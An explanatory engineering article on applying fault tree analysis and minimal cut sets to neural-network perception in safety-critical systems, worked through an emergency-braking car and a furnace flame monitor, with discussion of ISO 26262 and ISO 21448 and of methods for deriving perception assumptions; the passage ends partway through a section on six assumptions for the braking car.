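# Minimal cut sets for a learned perception component: which assumptions must hold to exclude a hazard

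## Fault trees, cut sets and perception in a control loop

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident, or another undesired system state, to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. H. A. Watson developed it at Bell Laboratories in 1962, under a US Air Force contract, to study the launch control system of the Minuteman I missile. Boeing began using it for civil aircraft around 1966, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded its own use after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) lists the Federal Aviation Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the car industry's standard ISO 26262 among the bodies and rules that require fault trees.

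Engineers developed fault tree analysis for systems with parts that break, such as pumps, valves and relays. Many cars and plants now also contain a neural network that turns camera images or other sensor data into a description of the surroundings, and such a network can contribute to an accident without breaking. An analyst can still draw a fault tree for such a system by using assumptions about the network in place of broken parts, but only some of the method still applies after that substitution.

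### A tree for two pumps

A fault tree starts from the top event, the one hazardous outcome under study. Below it the analyst writes its immediate causes, then the causes of those, and so on in small steps. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, advise analysts to "think myopically". If no water comes out of a faucet, the immediate causes are a plugged faucet and a lack of water at the faucet, and the water company appears only several steps further down. The tree ends at basic events, which the analyst does not break down any further. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Every event either occurs or does not, so the analyst has to count a pump that half works as either working or failed.

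Take a tank that needs cooling water. Two electric pumps feed it, either pump is enough on its own, and both run from one power supply. The top event T is "no water reaches the tank". Let A stand for a breakdown of pump 1, B for a breakdown of pump 2, and S for a failure of the supply. (Pipes and valves are left aside.) T requires both pumps to stop, which is an AND gate. Each pump stops if it breaks down or loses power, which is an OR gate. So S appears twice in the tree, once under each pump, although it is a single event. With "+" for OR and "·" for AND:

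$$T = (A + S)\cdot(B + S) = A\cdot B + A\cdot S + S\cdot B + S\cdot S = S + A\cdot B$$

The last step removes redundant events and combinations. It reduces "S and S" to S, and drops "pump 1 breaks down and the supply fails" because a supply failure is enough by itself.

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. In the cooling system, {A, S} and {A, B, S} are both cut sets. *Fault Tree Analysis*, by Ruijters and Stoelinga, formally defines a minimal cut set as a cut set of which no proper subset is a cut set. This means that if any event is removed, the remaining events no longer cause the top event. The cooling system has two minimal cut sets, {S} and {A, B}. A minimal cut set need not have the fewest members. {A, B} is larger than {S} but is still minimal, because neither pump's breakdown alone stops the water.

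Turning the formula round gives the conditions for safety. Writing a prime for "does not occur",

$$T' = S'\cdot(A' + B') = S'\cdot A' + S'\cdot B'$$

Each term on the right is a minimal path set, a smallest set of events whose non-occurrence guarantees that the top event does not occur. Water reaches the tank if the supply and pump 1 both work, or if the supply and pump 2 both work. The supply is in both sets, so any safety argument for this design depends on the supply working. Stamatelatos and colleagues remark that analysts often do not bother to work out the path sets, but these show more directly than cut sets what must hold to exclude a hazard.

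Small cut sets matter most. A set with one member, like {S}, is a single point of failure, and *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes conventional safety design as the effort to leave no such point uncovered. Small sets also tend to be more probable, because when every event is improbable, each further event that a combination needs makes the combination less probable still. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that it is therefore often enough to find only the sets with few members. This helps in practice, because some large trees have had more than a million minimal cut sets, and the algorithms that find them need a cutoff. But size is only a rough guide to a set's probability, and it stops being a guide if the events in the set tend to happen together.

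### The two probability rules

To put a number on the top event, analysts multiply within each minimal cut set and add across the sets:

$$P(T) \approx \sum_i P(M_i), \qquad P(M_i) = P(e_1)\,P(e_2)\cdots P(e_k)$$

where M_i is a minimal cut set and e_1 to e_k are its basic events. The multiplication is valid if the events are independent, meaning that the probability of all of them happening equals the product of their separate probabilities. For the pumps, this amounts to saying that news of a breakdown in pump 1 leaves the odds for pump 2 where they were. The addition is a good approximation if all the cut sets are rare.

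Suppose each pump fails in 1 mission out of 100 and the power supply fails in 1 out of 1,000. Then {A, B} contributes 0.0001, {S} contributes 0.001, and the total is 0.0011. The power supply accounts for about nine tenths of the risk. A third pump on the same supply would reduce the total only to about 0.001, while a second, separate supply would remove most of the risk.

Suppose an analyst calculates the probability that each pump stops for any reason (about 0.011) and multiplies the two. The result, 0.00012, is nine times too low because the calculation treats one failure of the supply as two independent failures. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate with the same event, of probability 0.1, on both inputs. The right answer is 0.1, but multiplication gives 0.01. Reducing the tree to its minimal cut sets before putting in numbers avoids this error for every shared event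 that the analyst has drawn.

Adding the probabilities of cut sets can only overstate the risk, because it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur at once. With ten independent cut sets of probability 0.1 each, the true probability is 0.65 and the sum is 1, a poor but conservative estimate. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the sum accurate to about 10 per cent when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of basic events within a cut set understates the risk when the failures tend to occur together, possibly by orders of magnitude.

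When several components fail together, the reason is usually a common cause, a single circumstance that affects them all. The handbook gives an example with three redundant components, each of which fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability 1 in a billion. If 1 per cent of failures instead have a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspection missed, the probability of losing all three is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher. Even if the share of common causes is only 0.1 per cent, the probability is still a thousand times the independent figure. In this example, the probability of total failure depends almost entirely on the share of common causes, and very little on whether the designer installed two components or three.

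An analyst can see a shared power supply on the diagram and draw the dependency. In the handbook's example, the harmful common causes are missing from the drawing: a design flaw, an installation error, a maintenance mistake, or a harsh environment. Ruijters and Stoelinga say that no automated method can find these from the tree alone. Experts have to go through the cut sets and ask whether one circumstance could cause every event in a set. Sets with similar members, such as two identical valves, are the natural place to start.

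### The control loop

The systems discussed here contain a closed loop. In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera records the road ahead, and a neural network turns the images into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. A controller, which is ordinary software, compares that list with the car's own speed and decides whether to brake. Braking slows the car, and the car's new position changes what the camera records next. The loop in a plant has the same stages, with a robot arm or a conveyor in place of the car. A sensor and the network that interprets its data form a channel. A car may have several channels, such as one for a camera and one for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

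The controller acts on the list because it has no other information about the road. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the car will not brake for them, even if the software and brakes work perfectly.

In a fault tree, no event may be among its own causes. A braking car comes close to violating this rule because the perception network's output affects the braking, the braking affects the next image, and that image affects the network's next output. The handbook by Stamatelatos and colleagues gives a rule for cutting such loops. When one subsystem depends on a signal from another, the analyst traces the signal back to the internal failures of the subsystem that sent it and stops there. The event "the controller brakes too late" would then have one branch for controller faults and another for bad information from perception, and the perception branch would not lead back to the controller.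 The result is what they call a snapshot of the system, at a given time and in a given configuration. A snapshot rarely leaves out anything important about a pump, but it may do so for a network whose inputs depend on its output a second earlier.

### Harm without a broken part

Fault tree analysts have long known that a component can do harm while working properly. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a drawbridge that suddenly lifts because the attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. The bridge responded correctly to the command, so they call this a fault rather than a failure. "Fault" is the broader term and covers any component being in the wrong state at the wrong time.

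The idea is even harder to apply to a neural network. Suppose the camera delivers a sharp image of a person crouching beside a car at dusk, and the network does not report a person. The processor has carried out every multiplication correctly, and the network's parameters are exactly those the manufacturer tested and released. Nor did the network receive a wrong command, because the image shows the street accurately. The network computes a function that gives the wrong answer for this image, and it would have given the same answer on the day it left the factory.

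For a long time, the rules for car electronics did not cover such a case. McDermid and colleagues describe traditional safety work as a search for failures, based on the implicit assumption that a system working as intended is safe. They think the car industry in particular may have overlooked this gap. ISO 26262, a series of standards on functional safety, covers malfunctions caused by random hardware failures or by systematic errors in hardware or software. It assumes that the intended function is safe. Its companion standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise in a system free of the faults in ISO 26262, and lists functions that use machine learning as a case to which this particularly applies. For the braking car, the two standards divide the work roughly as follows.

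| What goes wrong | Standard that covers it |
|---|---|
| A circuit in the camera burns out, or the controller's code contains an error | ISO 26262 |
| The network overlooks a crouching person, with all hardware and software in order | ISO 21448 |
| The driver foreseeably misuses the function | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| An attacker exploits a security hole in the car | ISO/SAE 21434 |

In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency is a weakness of a component that works as built. The cause can be a specification that leaves something out or an element that does not perform well enough, such as a network that detects crouching people poorly. The standard's term for a circumstance in the world that turns the insufficiency into unsafe behaviour is a triggering condition, here the crouching person at dusk. Neither causes harm alone. A car with this network can make thousands of trips without incident,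 and a crouching person does not trigger unsafe behaviour in a car that detects them.

A network that misses crouching people could be said to have a systematic fault, like any other software bug. ISO concedes that this reading is possible but treats such misses separately from faults because the countermeasures differ. The concession seems right, but the distinction matters less for a fault tree than for a standard, because a tree can combine both kinds of event. A lidar with a dead circuit falls under ISO 26262 and a camera network that misses a crouching person falls under ISO 21448, but if the car hits someone only when both occur, the two belong in one minimal cut set.

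A fault tree can represent a network's failure with an INHIBIT gate, which lets an event through only while some enabling condition holds. The handbook's example is a rubber sealing ring that loses its resilience only below a critical temperature. A network's weakness is always present, so its probability of failure depends almost entirely on the probability of the condition. The probability of a basic event therefore means something different for a network than for a pump. Engineers usually assume that a pump has a constant failure rate λ, so the probability that it breaks down within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. A network does not wear out, and the useful figure is the share of encounters on the road in which it goes wrong. That share depends on the roads, the weather and the people as much as on the network. This is also a reason to be wary of multiplying the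 failure probabilities of a camera channel and a lidar channel. Both face the same person on the same evening, so their failures may be less independent than those of two pumps.

### From failed components to violated assumptions

For these reasons, the basic events of a perception system should be called "violated assumptions" rather than "component failures". An assumption here is a statement about the network, its inputs or its surroundings that is either true or violated in a given encounter, and that evidence can count for or against. One example is "The camera channel reports a pedestrian in the car's path early enough to brake". "The network is robust" is not an assumption in this sense, because nobody could say whether it held in a particular encounter.

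The definitions carry over with little change. A minimal cut set becomes a smallest combination of violated assumptions that produces the hazard, and a minimal path set becomes a smallest set of assumptions that excludes the hazard if they all hold. A car with two channels, either of which can trigger the brakes, has the same structure as the cooling system. The pump failures correspond to "the camera channel misses the pedestrian" and "the lidar channel misses the pedestrian". The power supply corresponds to an assumption on which both channels rely, such as that the pedestrian comes into view in time for the car to stop.

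A claim that a hazard is excluded is only as sound as the fault tree behind it, which contains only the causes the analyst judged realistic. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) make the general point in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's original manual, that a system model is a perception of reality, and that a decision based on a grossly wrong model will be grossly wrong too. Engineers can draw on decades of records of how pumps break, but there is no comparable catalogue of the ways a given network can fail to perceive a street correctly.

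Whether the method works for learned perception therefore depends on whether an analyst can list the smallest sets of violated assumptions that lead to the hazard, and whether the analyst can validly multiply the probabilities within each set. Listing the sets requires assumptions that are clearly either met or violated, a tree whose logic fits the loop, and some grounds for thinking that no important event is missing. Multiplying the probabilities requires independence or a measured substitute for it. A list of cut sets can be correct and useful to a designer even when every product calculated from it is far too small.

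## Stating the hazard and what the controller needs from perception

An analyst starts a fault tree by choosing the top event. For a car with automatic emergency braking, a good choice is "the car does not brake in time for a pedestrian in its path". This describes the vehicle's behavior, and an observer could tell whether it happened. PTC's *System Definition*, a manual for fault tree software, advises analysts to state when the event happens as well as what happens, because a vague top event makes the tree large and unfocused. Here, the event happens during an encounter with a pedestrian inside the car's operating domain, the range of roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for.

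The hazard is a better top event for the fault tree than "the network errs", even though the network is the part that nobody fully understands. A tree built under "the network errs" has no place for a brake fault, or for a second sensor that would have detected the pedestrian. It also has to account for many errors that never hurt anyone.

### Which errors matter

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, estimated how many perception errors are harmless. They ran three detection systems on two datasets of recorded drives. They scored each missed car or truck by the hardest braking the car would have needed while the miss lasted, and each phantom one by the speed the car would have lost by braking for it. Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. Even the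 share above the thresholds overstates the danger, because the filter that selected possible collisions had no map of the lanes. In one dataset, about 90 per cent of the missed cars with critical scores were not in the car's path.

In the most striking case, one system missed a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The braking required never exceeded 2.4 m/s², which is moderate, but this figure may understate the hazard. The test compared the system's output with a recording and did not let the output control anything. In the recording, the car slowed down along with the vehicle ahead, but a car that depended on that system might not have slowed.

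High overall accuracy does not guarantee safety either. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for perception, points out that systems with high scores on the usual detection metrics can still make errors that lead to severe accidents.

A perception error matters only if the controller would have acted differently without it. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by inserting a hypothetical object at a location, running the planner (the software that chooses the car's action), and checking whether the action changes. The locations where it changes form a corridor ahead of the car, whose extent depends on the car's speed and path. The corridor vanishes once the car is already braking as hard as it can. Examining only this corridor and the detections behind the current action at high resolution gave the same action as a full high-resolution image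 on 97.5 to 98.7 per cent of frames, with 22 to 27 per cent of the pixels. An analyst building a fault tree can use the same test to decide which missed detections belong under the top event.

Some errors are dangerous only if they last. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) studied this for a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, with a detector that runs 10 times a second. Using simulations and physics, they found that braking must be interrupted for at least 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames, to cause a crash. But the detector feeds a tracker, a program that keeps a record of objects between frames and drops an object only after 9 consecutive misses. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames. The order of the misses also matters, since two separate runs of 9 are harmless even though they total 18.

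Salay and colleagues therefore define a hazardous misperception as a driving scenario paired with a pattern of errors that causes a crash in that scenario. They take the scenarios from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. They also require evidence that the pattern is necessary, meaning that without it, perception does not cause a crash in that scenario. An analyst needs this evidence to exclude a hazard. Showing that 14 misses can cause a crash is easier, but it doesn't rule out other patterns that also cause one.

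### Sixteen frames

The running example is a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, towards a pedestrian who stands in its path and comes into view 40 m ahead. The car brakes at 7 m/s². The delay between capturing an image and starting to brake is 0.3 seconds, the same as Kaul and colleagues assume. The camera delivers 10 frames a second, and the network processes each one. For now the camera is the only sensor.

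The stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the distance covered while braking:

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.9 \times 0.3 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 4.2 + 13.8 = 18.0 \text{ m}$$

That leaves 22 m of the original 40 m, which the car covers in

$$t_s = \frac{40 - 18.0}{13.9} \approx 1.6 \text{ s}$$

This is the slack, the time during which a first detection still comes early enough. If the camera takes a frame at the moment the pedestrian comes into view, the sixteenth frame follows 1.5 seconds later, still in time, and the seventeenth comes about a hundredth of a second too late. The hazard therefore occurs only if the network misses the pedestrian in all 16 frames. In this example, a persistent miss is a failure to detect someone that lasts until the controller can no longer act in time.

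*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives a general formula for a similar braking system. The guaranteed number of frames is rf/v rounded down, where r is the spare distance, f the frame rate and v the speed. For this car the formula gives 15, because the pedestrian may come into view just after the camera takes a frame. The example keeps the more usual 16.

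The result also assumes that the controller starts braking after a single detection and keeps braking until the car stops, whatever the network reports next. A designer might prefer to wait for three detections in a row, to avoid braking for objects that aren't there. The controller would then need much more from the same network, because five misses would be enough to cause the hazard if they fell on every third frame.

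Road conditions change the number just as much. The table varies one condition at a time and leaves the others as in the example.

| Situation | Stopping distance | Slack | Frames the network must miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 18.0 m | 1.59 s | 16 |
| Speed of 30 km/h | 7.5 m | 3.91 s | 40 |
| Speed of 70 km/h | 32.8 m | 0.37 s | 4 |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 28.3 m | 0.84 s | 9 |
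| Pedestrian comes into view at 20 m | 18.0 m | 0.15 s | 2 |

So the top event has to include the conditions, or the analyst has to build the tree for the worst case. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) shows a related effect in a model of driving. At high speed, a given probability of perception failure harmed safety more on open road than at intersections, while at low speed it did more harm at intersections.

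The top event also leaves out how bad the collision is. The car hits the pedestrian at about 5 km/h if the first detection comes in the seventeenth frame, and at about 36 km/h if it comes half a second later. A fault tree has one top event that either happens or doesn't, so both collisions count as the same event. Salay and colleagues suggest building a parallel argument for each level of severity, and an analyst can likewise build a separate tree for each level. The example counts any contact as the hazard.

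A requirement on perception can fail to exclude the hazard even if it covers sequences of frames. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, limits the rate of missed pedestrians within 50 m to 7 per cent. It also requires that, in 99 per cent of five-image sequences taken at 10 images a second, the network miss each pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image. For the car in the example, this second requirement is far stricter than necessary in those 99 per cent of sequences, because one detection in 16 frames is enough. But it places no limit on misses in the remaining 1 per cent. If those sequences all involve the same few pedestrians, a system could satisfy the requirement and still hit them. The probability of 16 misses in a row depends on this kind of clustering, which a per-frame miss rate does not measure.

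### A furnace flame

In a plant, the physical process determines how quickly perception must detect a hazard. Suppose a camera watches the flame of a gas furnace, a network outputs "flame" or "no flame" 10 times a second, and a controller closes the gas valve when the flame is out. If the flame dies and gas keeps flowing, the furnace can explode. Engineers have calculated from the gas flow and the size of the chamber that the mixture becomes dangerous after 4 seconds, so the top event is "gas flows for more than 4 seconds without a flame". If the valve takes 1 second to close, perception has 3 seconds, or 30 frames, to detect that the flame is out. If the operators double the gas flow and the limit falls to 2 seconds, perception has only 1 second, or 10 frames.

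The dangerous error here is a false report of a flame, whereas in the pedestrian case it was a missed detection. Brickwork still glowing after the flame has died might cause that error in all 30 frames. Because flames flicker, a designer may also have the controller wait for ten "no flame" reports in a row before it shuts the furnace down. Three false reports of a flame, in the tenth, twentieth and thirtieth frames, are then enough to keep the gas on too long.

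### Computing the weakest assumption

Simple arithmetic is enough for the braking car because its controller makes only one decision. A steering controller makes a new decision with every frame, and whether a wrong report does harm depends on the reports before and after it. Researchers often don't state this connection between perception and safety. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that safety guarantees came with assumptions about perception less often than guarantees of feasibility or performance did.

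*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the assumption automatically. It divides the system into M₁, which contains the controller and the dynamics (how the vehicle moves in response to commands), and M₂, which contains the sensor and the network. It models M₁ as a finite set of states with labelled transitions between them, and does not model M₂. The two parts exchange the vehicle's actual state, which the sensor records, and estimates of that state, which the network outputs.

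Before computing anything, they check that M₁ is safe when every estimate is correct. If it isn't, the fault lies in the controller and no network can repair it. Then they let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and compute the weakest assumption A, the least demanding condition on perception under which the system stays safe. For a safety property P,

$$M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P \quad\text{if and only if}\quad M_2 \models A$$

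where ∥ means that the two halves run together and ⊨ means "satisfies". Every network and sensor that meet A keep the system safe, and any that violate A can make it unsafe.

The algorithm has five steps. The braking car can illustrate them if the model contains only the 16 reports that arrive in time, each either "seen" or "missed".

1. Combine M₁ with the safety property, adding an error state that the system enters when it breaks the property, and hide everything except the exchange with perception. For the car, the error state is a collision.
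2. Propagate the error backward across every transition that perception cannot influence, which means hidden steps and changes in the actual state. An undetected pedestrian is hit more than a second after the sixteenth miss, but by then no report can prevent it. The error label therefore moves back to the moment just after that miss.
3. Determinize the model. Different situations can produce the same reports, so the algorithm groups all the states the system could be in after a given sequence. If any state in the group is an error, the whole group counts as one. Suppose the pedestrian may come into view at either 40 m or 20 m and the reports do not reveal which. Two initial misses then count as an error in both cases, because at 20 m they lead to a collision.
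4. Add a "sink" state for reports that M₁ never takes in at a given point, and place no restriction on them. For the car, these are the reports after braking has begun.
5. Remove the error state and all transitions into it. The sequences that remain are the safe ones.

With the pedestrian at 40 m, the result for the car is that at least one of the 16 reports must be "seen", the same condition the arithmetic gave.

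Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the algorithm to an experimental system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the coarsest model, distance and heading each have three possible values, so the network has nine possible outputs. M₁ has 99 states, and the weakest assumption on the estimates alone has 7. In the finest model, the network has 303 possible outputs and M₁ has 92,709 states. The assumption has only 301 states, and a laptop computed it in 82 seconds.

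The assumption permits many wrong answers. A plane that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead stays safe if the network keeps reporting that the plane is left of the line and turned back towards it, because the controller goes straight in either case. When the plane is well to the right and turned further right, three of the nine outputs are acceptable. Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left. The other six outputs lead to a violation.

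A designer can state the assumption in terms of the estimates alone or of both the estimates and the actual state. An assumption on the estimates alone is easier to monitor at runtime, because the system may not have access to the plane's actual state, although other sensors can sometimes supply it. This kind of assumption is also stricter, for the reason in step 3, and for some systems none exists.

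The method cannot show that the network meets the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the changing light precisely. They instead measured how often TaxiNet gave each output on 11,108 images and put those frequencies into a probabilistic model. For both versions of the network they tested, the probability of violating the estimates-only assumption approached 1 as the run got longer, though much more slowly for the more accurate version. Since that assumption is stricter than necessary, a violation doesn't always mean that the plane would have left the taxiway.

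The guarantee also holds only for the modeled controller and dynamics. If the real plane responds to a command in a way the model leaves out, the computed assumption may be too weak.

### Fitting the assumption to a real network

Another approach starts from a particular network's behaviour. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, replaced the perception system with an abstraction, a simple rule that gives a set of possible outputs for each true state. In a simulation of a lane-keeping car, they divided the car's positions and headings into cells. For each cell, a linear regression on sampled images estimated the network's typical output for each state. An optimizer then found how far an output could stray from that estimate before the controller broke the safety condition, which gave a disc of safe outputs for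 every state in the cell. A program checker confirmed that the controller code was safe for any output inside the discs.

The disc is easier to understand than a table of permitted sequences, and its centre follows the network's typical bias. But the disc is generally not the weakest assumption, because its fixed shape can exclude safe outputs. How often the real network's outputs stay inside the disc has to be measured. Hsieh and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent did in several of their smallest cells.

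The figure was low in a band of cells that included those where the car was centred and pointing straight ahead, because the safety condition did not allow the tracking error to grow from one step to the next. A perfectly centred car has no room for error under that rule, although it is in no danger of leaving the lane. This is the same mistake as choosing "the network errs" as a top event, because a condition stricter than the hazard requires produces violations that don't matter. The paper also warns against reading the percentages as probabilities of safety, since states and environments were sampled uniformly rather than in proportion to how often they occur in traffic.

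Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use this kind of rule in reverse while the car is driving. Their system estimates the set of true states that could have produced the network's output. It then picks the riskiest one, such as the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead, and passes it to the controller. They prove that the car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and a command that is safe for a riskier state is also safe for a less risky one.

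They tested this in a driving simulator on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only 9 were safe with the real networks, all of them in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe cases safe and added 2.8 per cent to the driving time on average. In the other 12 cases, the true state was outside the estimated set at some point, so the condition of the proof did not hold. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. A drive consists of many frames, and missing the true state in a few of them at the wrong moment can be enough to cause a crash.

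All of these methods prove that the loop is safe if perception meets some condition, so they also need evidence that it does. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a fixed bound on the perception error as the condition. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates error bounds from data, separately for different regions of the state space. Its guarantee therefore holds with high confidence over random starting conditions, not for every possible state.

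An analyst can build a fault tree without a proof that the network meets the condition, because the tree treats a violation as an event that may happen. But the analyst does need a separate assumption for each sensor, and Păsăreanu and colleagues leave splitting one assumption among several sensors to future work. For emergency braking, the split is simple. If the car also has a lidar channel that works at the same rate and can trigger the brakes by itself, the combined assumption fails only when both channels miss the pedestrian in all 16 frames.

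## Turning assumptions about the network into basic events

When the braking car has a camera and a lidar, the perception side of the tree is a single AND gate with a persistent miss by each channel below it. If the analyst treats these two misses as basic events, the tree is correct, but its only minimal cut set is "both channels miss", which was already known before the tree was drawn. The analyst can't tell from it which pedestrians or weather to test, or that one bank of fog might cause both misses. To learn more, the analyst has to ask what each channel relies on and write down each answer as an assumption.

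### Four tests

An assumption needs a stated scope to be usable. "The camera network detects pedestrians" does not specify the distance, the lighting or how soon detection must happen. Here the scope is the encounter in the running example, and "detects" means that the network reports the pedestrian in at least one of the 16 frames that arrive in time.

The second test is that an assumption must, by definition, be either true or violated in each encounter, which rules out rates. "The network misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians" describes thousands of encounters and can be true even when the network misses the person now in front of the car. The rate can still supply the probability of a basic event once the analyst has worded that event for a single encounter.

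Third, it must be possible to gather evidence for or against the assumption. "The network understands what a pedestrian is" fails this condition because no test result would settle whether it is true. Finally, a violation of the assumption must be able to contribute to the top event. If the network's estimate of a pedestrian's height is off by 20 cm, the controller still brakes.

The assumption "the training data are representative" fails the second test because it compares a dataset with all traffic, so nothing about one pedestrian on one evening could show whether it holds. If it is false, it is false in every encounter, including those in which the car brakes correctly. The analyst should ask instead what unrepresentative data would lead to on the road. If few training images show people crouching, for example, or few were taken after sunset, two better assumptions are "the network detects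 pedestrians of this appearance" and "the light is within the trained range". Each holds in some encounters and not in others, and the contents of the dataset are evidence about how often.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* defines an assumption more loosely, as any statement that could be either true or false of a real system, its surroundings, the model of it and the data behind that model. This excludes "We assume the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing would count as a violation. It includes "no distribution shift", which means that what the system observes in operation follows the same statistical distribution as the data used to build it. That is a reasonable premise for a theorem, but it makes a poor basic event because engineers can test it with enough observations but can't settle it from a single encounter.

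### What published proofs assume

Existing safety proofs contain few perception assumptions that an analyst could copy. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, and tagged each by subject. Assumptions about the mathematical model of the system received 53.8 per cent of the tags, while those about sensing and perception together received 8.5 per cent, although safety was the most common guarantee.

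The papers rarely made assumptions specific to neural networks, even for systems that contained one. The few they made mostly concerned properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how much a small change in the input can change the output. More often, the papers treated the network as another smooth function in the model. If a guarantee based on that treatment fails on the road, nobody can tell whether the network caused the failure.

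These percentages are rough. The survey's team tagged by hand and acknowledges that some assumptions about perception may have been filed under its broadest tag, "system abstraction". The sample also favours papers on modelling and verification over reports from deployed systems, and page limits may explain some of the omissions. Still, a lot of tags would have to be wrong to close the gap between 54 per cent and 8.5 per cent.

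The survey does cite one proof in which the sensing assumption is stated in full. Yang and Ozay assume that at most k measurements are missing in every window of m. The braking car needs an assumption of the same form, with m = 16 and k = 15, which an engineer could check against a log of any encounter. The survey recommends that other researchers report latency limits, bounds on sensor dropouts and minimum detection rates for the classes that matter to safety. A latency limit can go into a fault tree as it stands, but a minimum detection rate can't, for the reason given above.

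### Kinds of assumption

It helps to go through the assumptions by kind, because each kind needs a different sort of care.

Assumptions about the operating domain concern the light, the weather and the road, and it is difficult to choose how specific to make them. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) arranges such conditions in layers, from environmental conditions down to weather, then fog, then light, medium or heavy fog. It is sensible to stop at the layer where the sensors start to behave differently. For example, "fog" is too coarse if both sensors work in light fog but fail in heavy fog.

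Some road conditions belong in the scope rather than among the basic events. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, sort conditions by whether they affect what the sensors record and whether they affect the harm that follows from a failure to brake. An obstacle's colour affects only what the sensors record, road friction affects only the harm, and the obstacle's presence affects both. Friction therefore belongs in the scope. On a wet road the network has 9 frames instead of 16 to detect the obstacle, so the detection requirement is stricter.

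Sensor and calibration assumptions need a numerical error limit, which can be derived from the geometry of the hazard. In *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, Schönemann, Winner and colleagues derived such limits for cars that park themselves. Their tree starts with three broad failures, in sensing, planning or acting, any of which breaks a safety goal. They then split sensing into uncertainty about an object's state (its position, size and speed), its existence and its class. For position, they took the narrowest permitted lane, 2.75 m, and the widest permitted vehicle, 2.50 m. That leaves 12.5 cm on each side for all errors in locating the car and the object, or 6.25 cm for each if the margin is split equally.

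A third kind of assumption is about detecting a class of objects, such as children or people in wheelchairs. A fourth is about persistence, meaning how long an error lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima put error patterns over time into the tree as events, such as the total time an obstacle goes undetected during an approach, whether in one long gap or several short ones. A separate persistence assumption is worthwhile if the controller waits for several detections in a row. The controller in the running example needs only one, so the word "detects" already covers persistence.

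The last kind concerns monitors. A monitor's failure causes harm only when something else has gone wrong that the monitor should have caught.

### Six assumptions for the braking car

The table lists the six assumptions for the running example. A capital letter stands for an assumption and the same letter in lower case for its violation, so c2 is the event that the light is outside the trained range.

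| Assumption | Violation | Kind | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: the camera network detects pedestrians of this appearance | c1 | Class of objects, persistence | Test encounters sorted by posture, size and clothing |
| C2: the light is within the trained range | c2 | Operating domain | Light levels in the training images and on the road |
| L1: the lidar network detects pedestrians with few returns | l1 | Class of objects, persistence | Staged encounters with small or poorly reflecting targets |
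| W: no fog or spray blinds both sensors | w | Operating domain | Sensor tests in fog and spray, weather records |
| K: the calibration is within tolerance | k | Sensor and calibration | Checks against targets at known positions |
| M: the monitor flags degraded input in time | m | Monitor | Tests with deliberately degraded input |

C1 needs careful wording because a miss at night could otherwise count as c1, c2 or both, and the analyst couldn't say what to repair. The event c1 therefore occurs if the camera network would miss this person in all 16 frames even in familiar light, in clear air and with a well-calibrated camera. The drawback is that, for a night-time encounter, only a re-enactment or a simulation can show whether the network would have missed the person by day. L1 works the same way for the lidar. A return is a laser pulse that comes back to the sensor, and a small person in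 dark clothing may produce only a handful.

C2 concerns only the camera, because a lidar supplies its own light. The tree treats c2 as sufficient to disable the camera channel, even though unfamiliar light doesn't guarantee a miss. Networks often cope with conditions somewhat outside their training. Treating c2 this way overstates the risk, but it is the cautious choice if the aim is to exclude the hazard.

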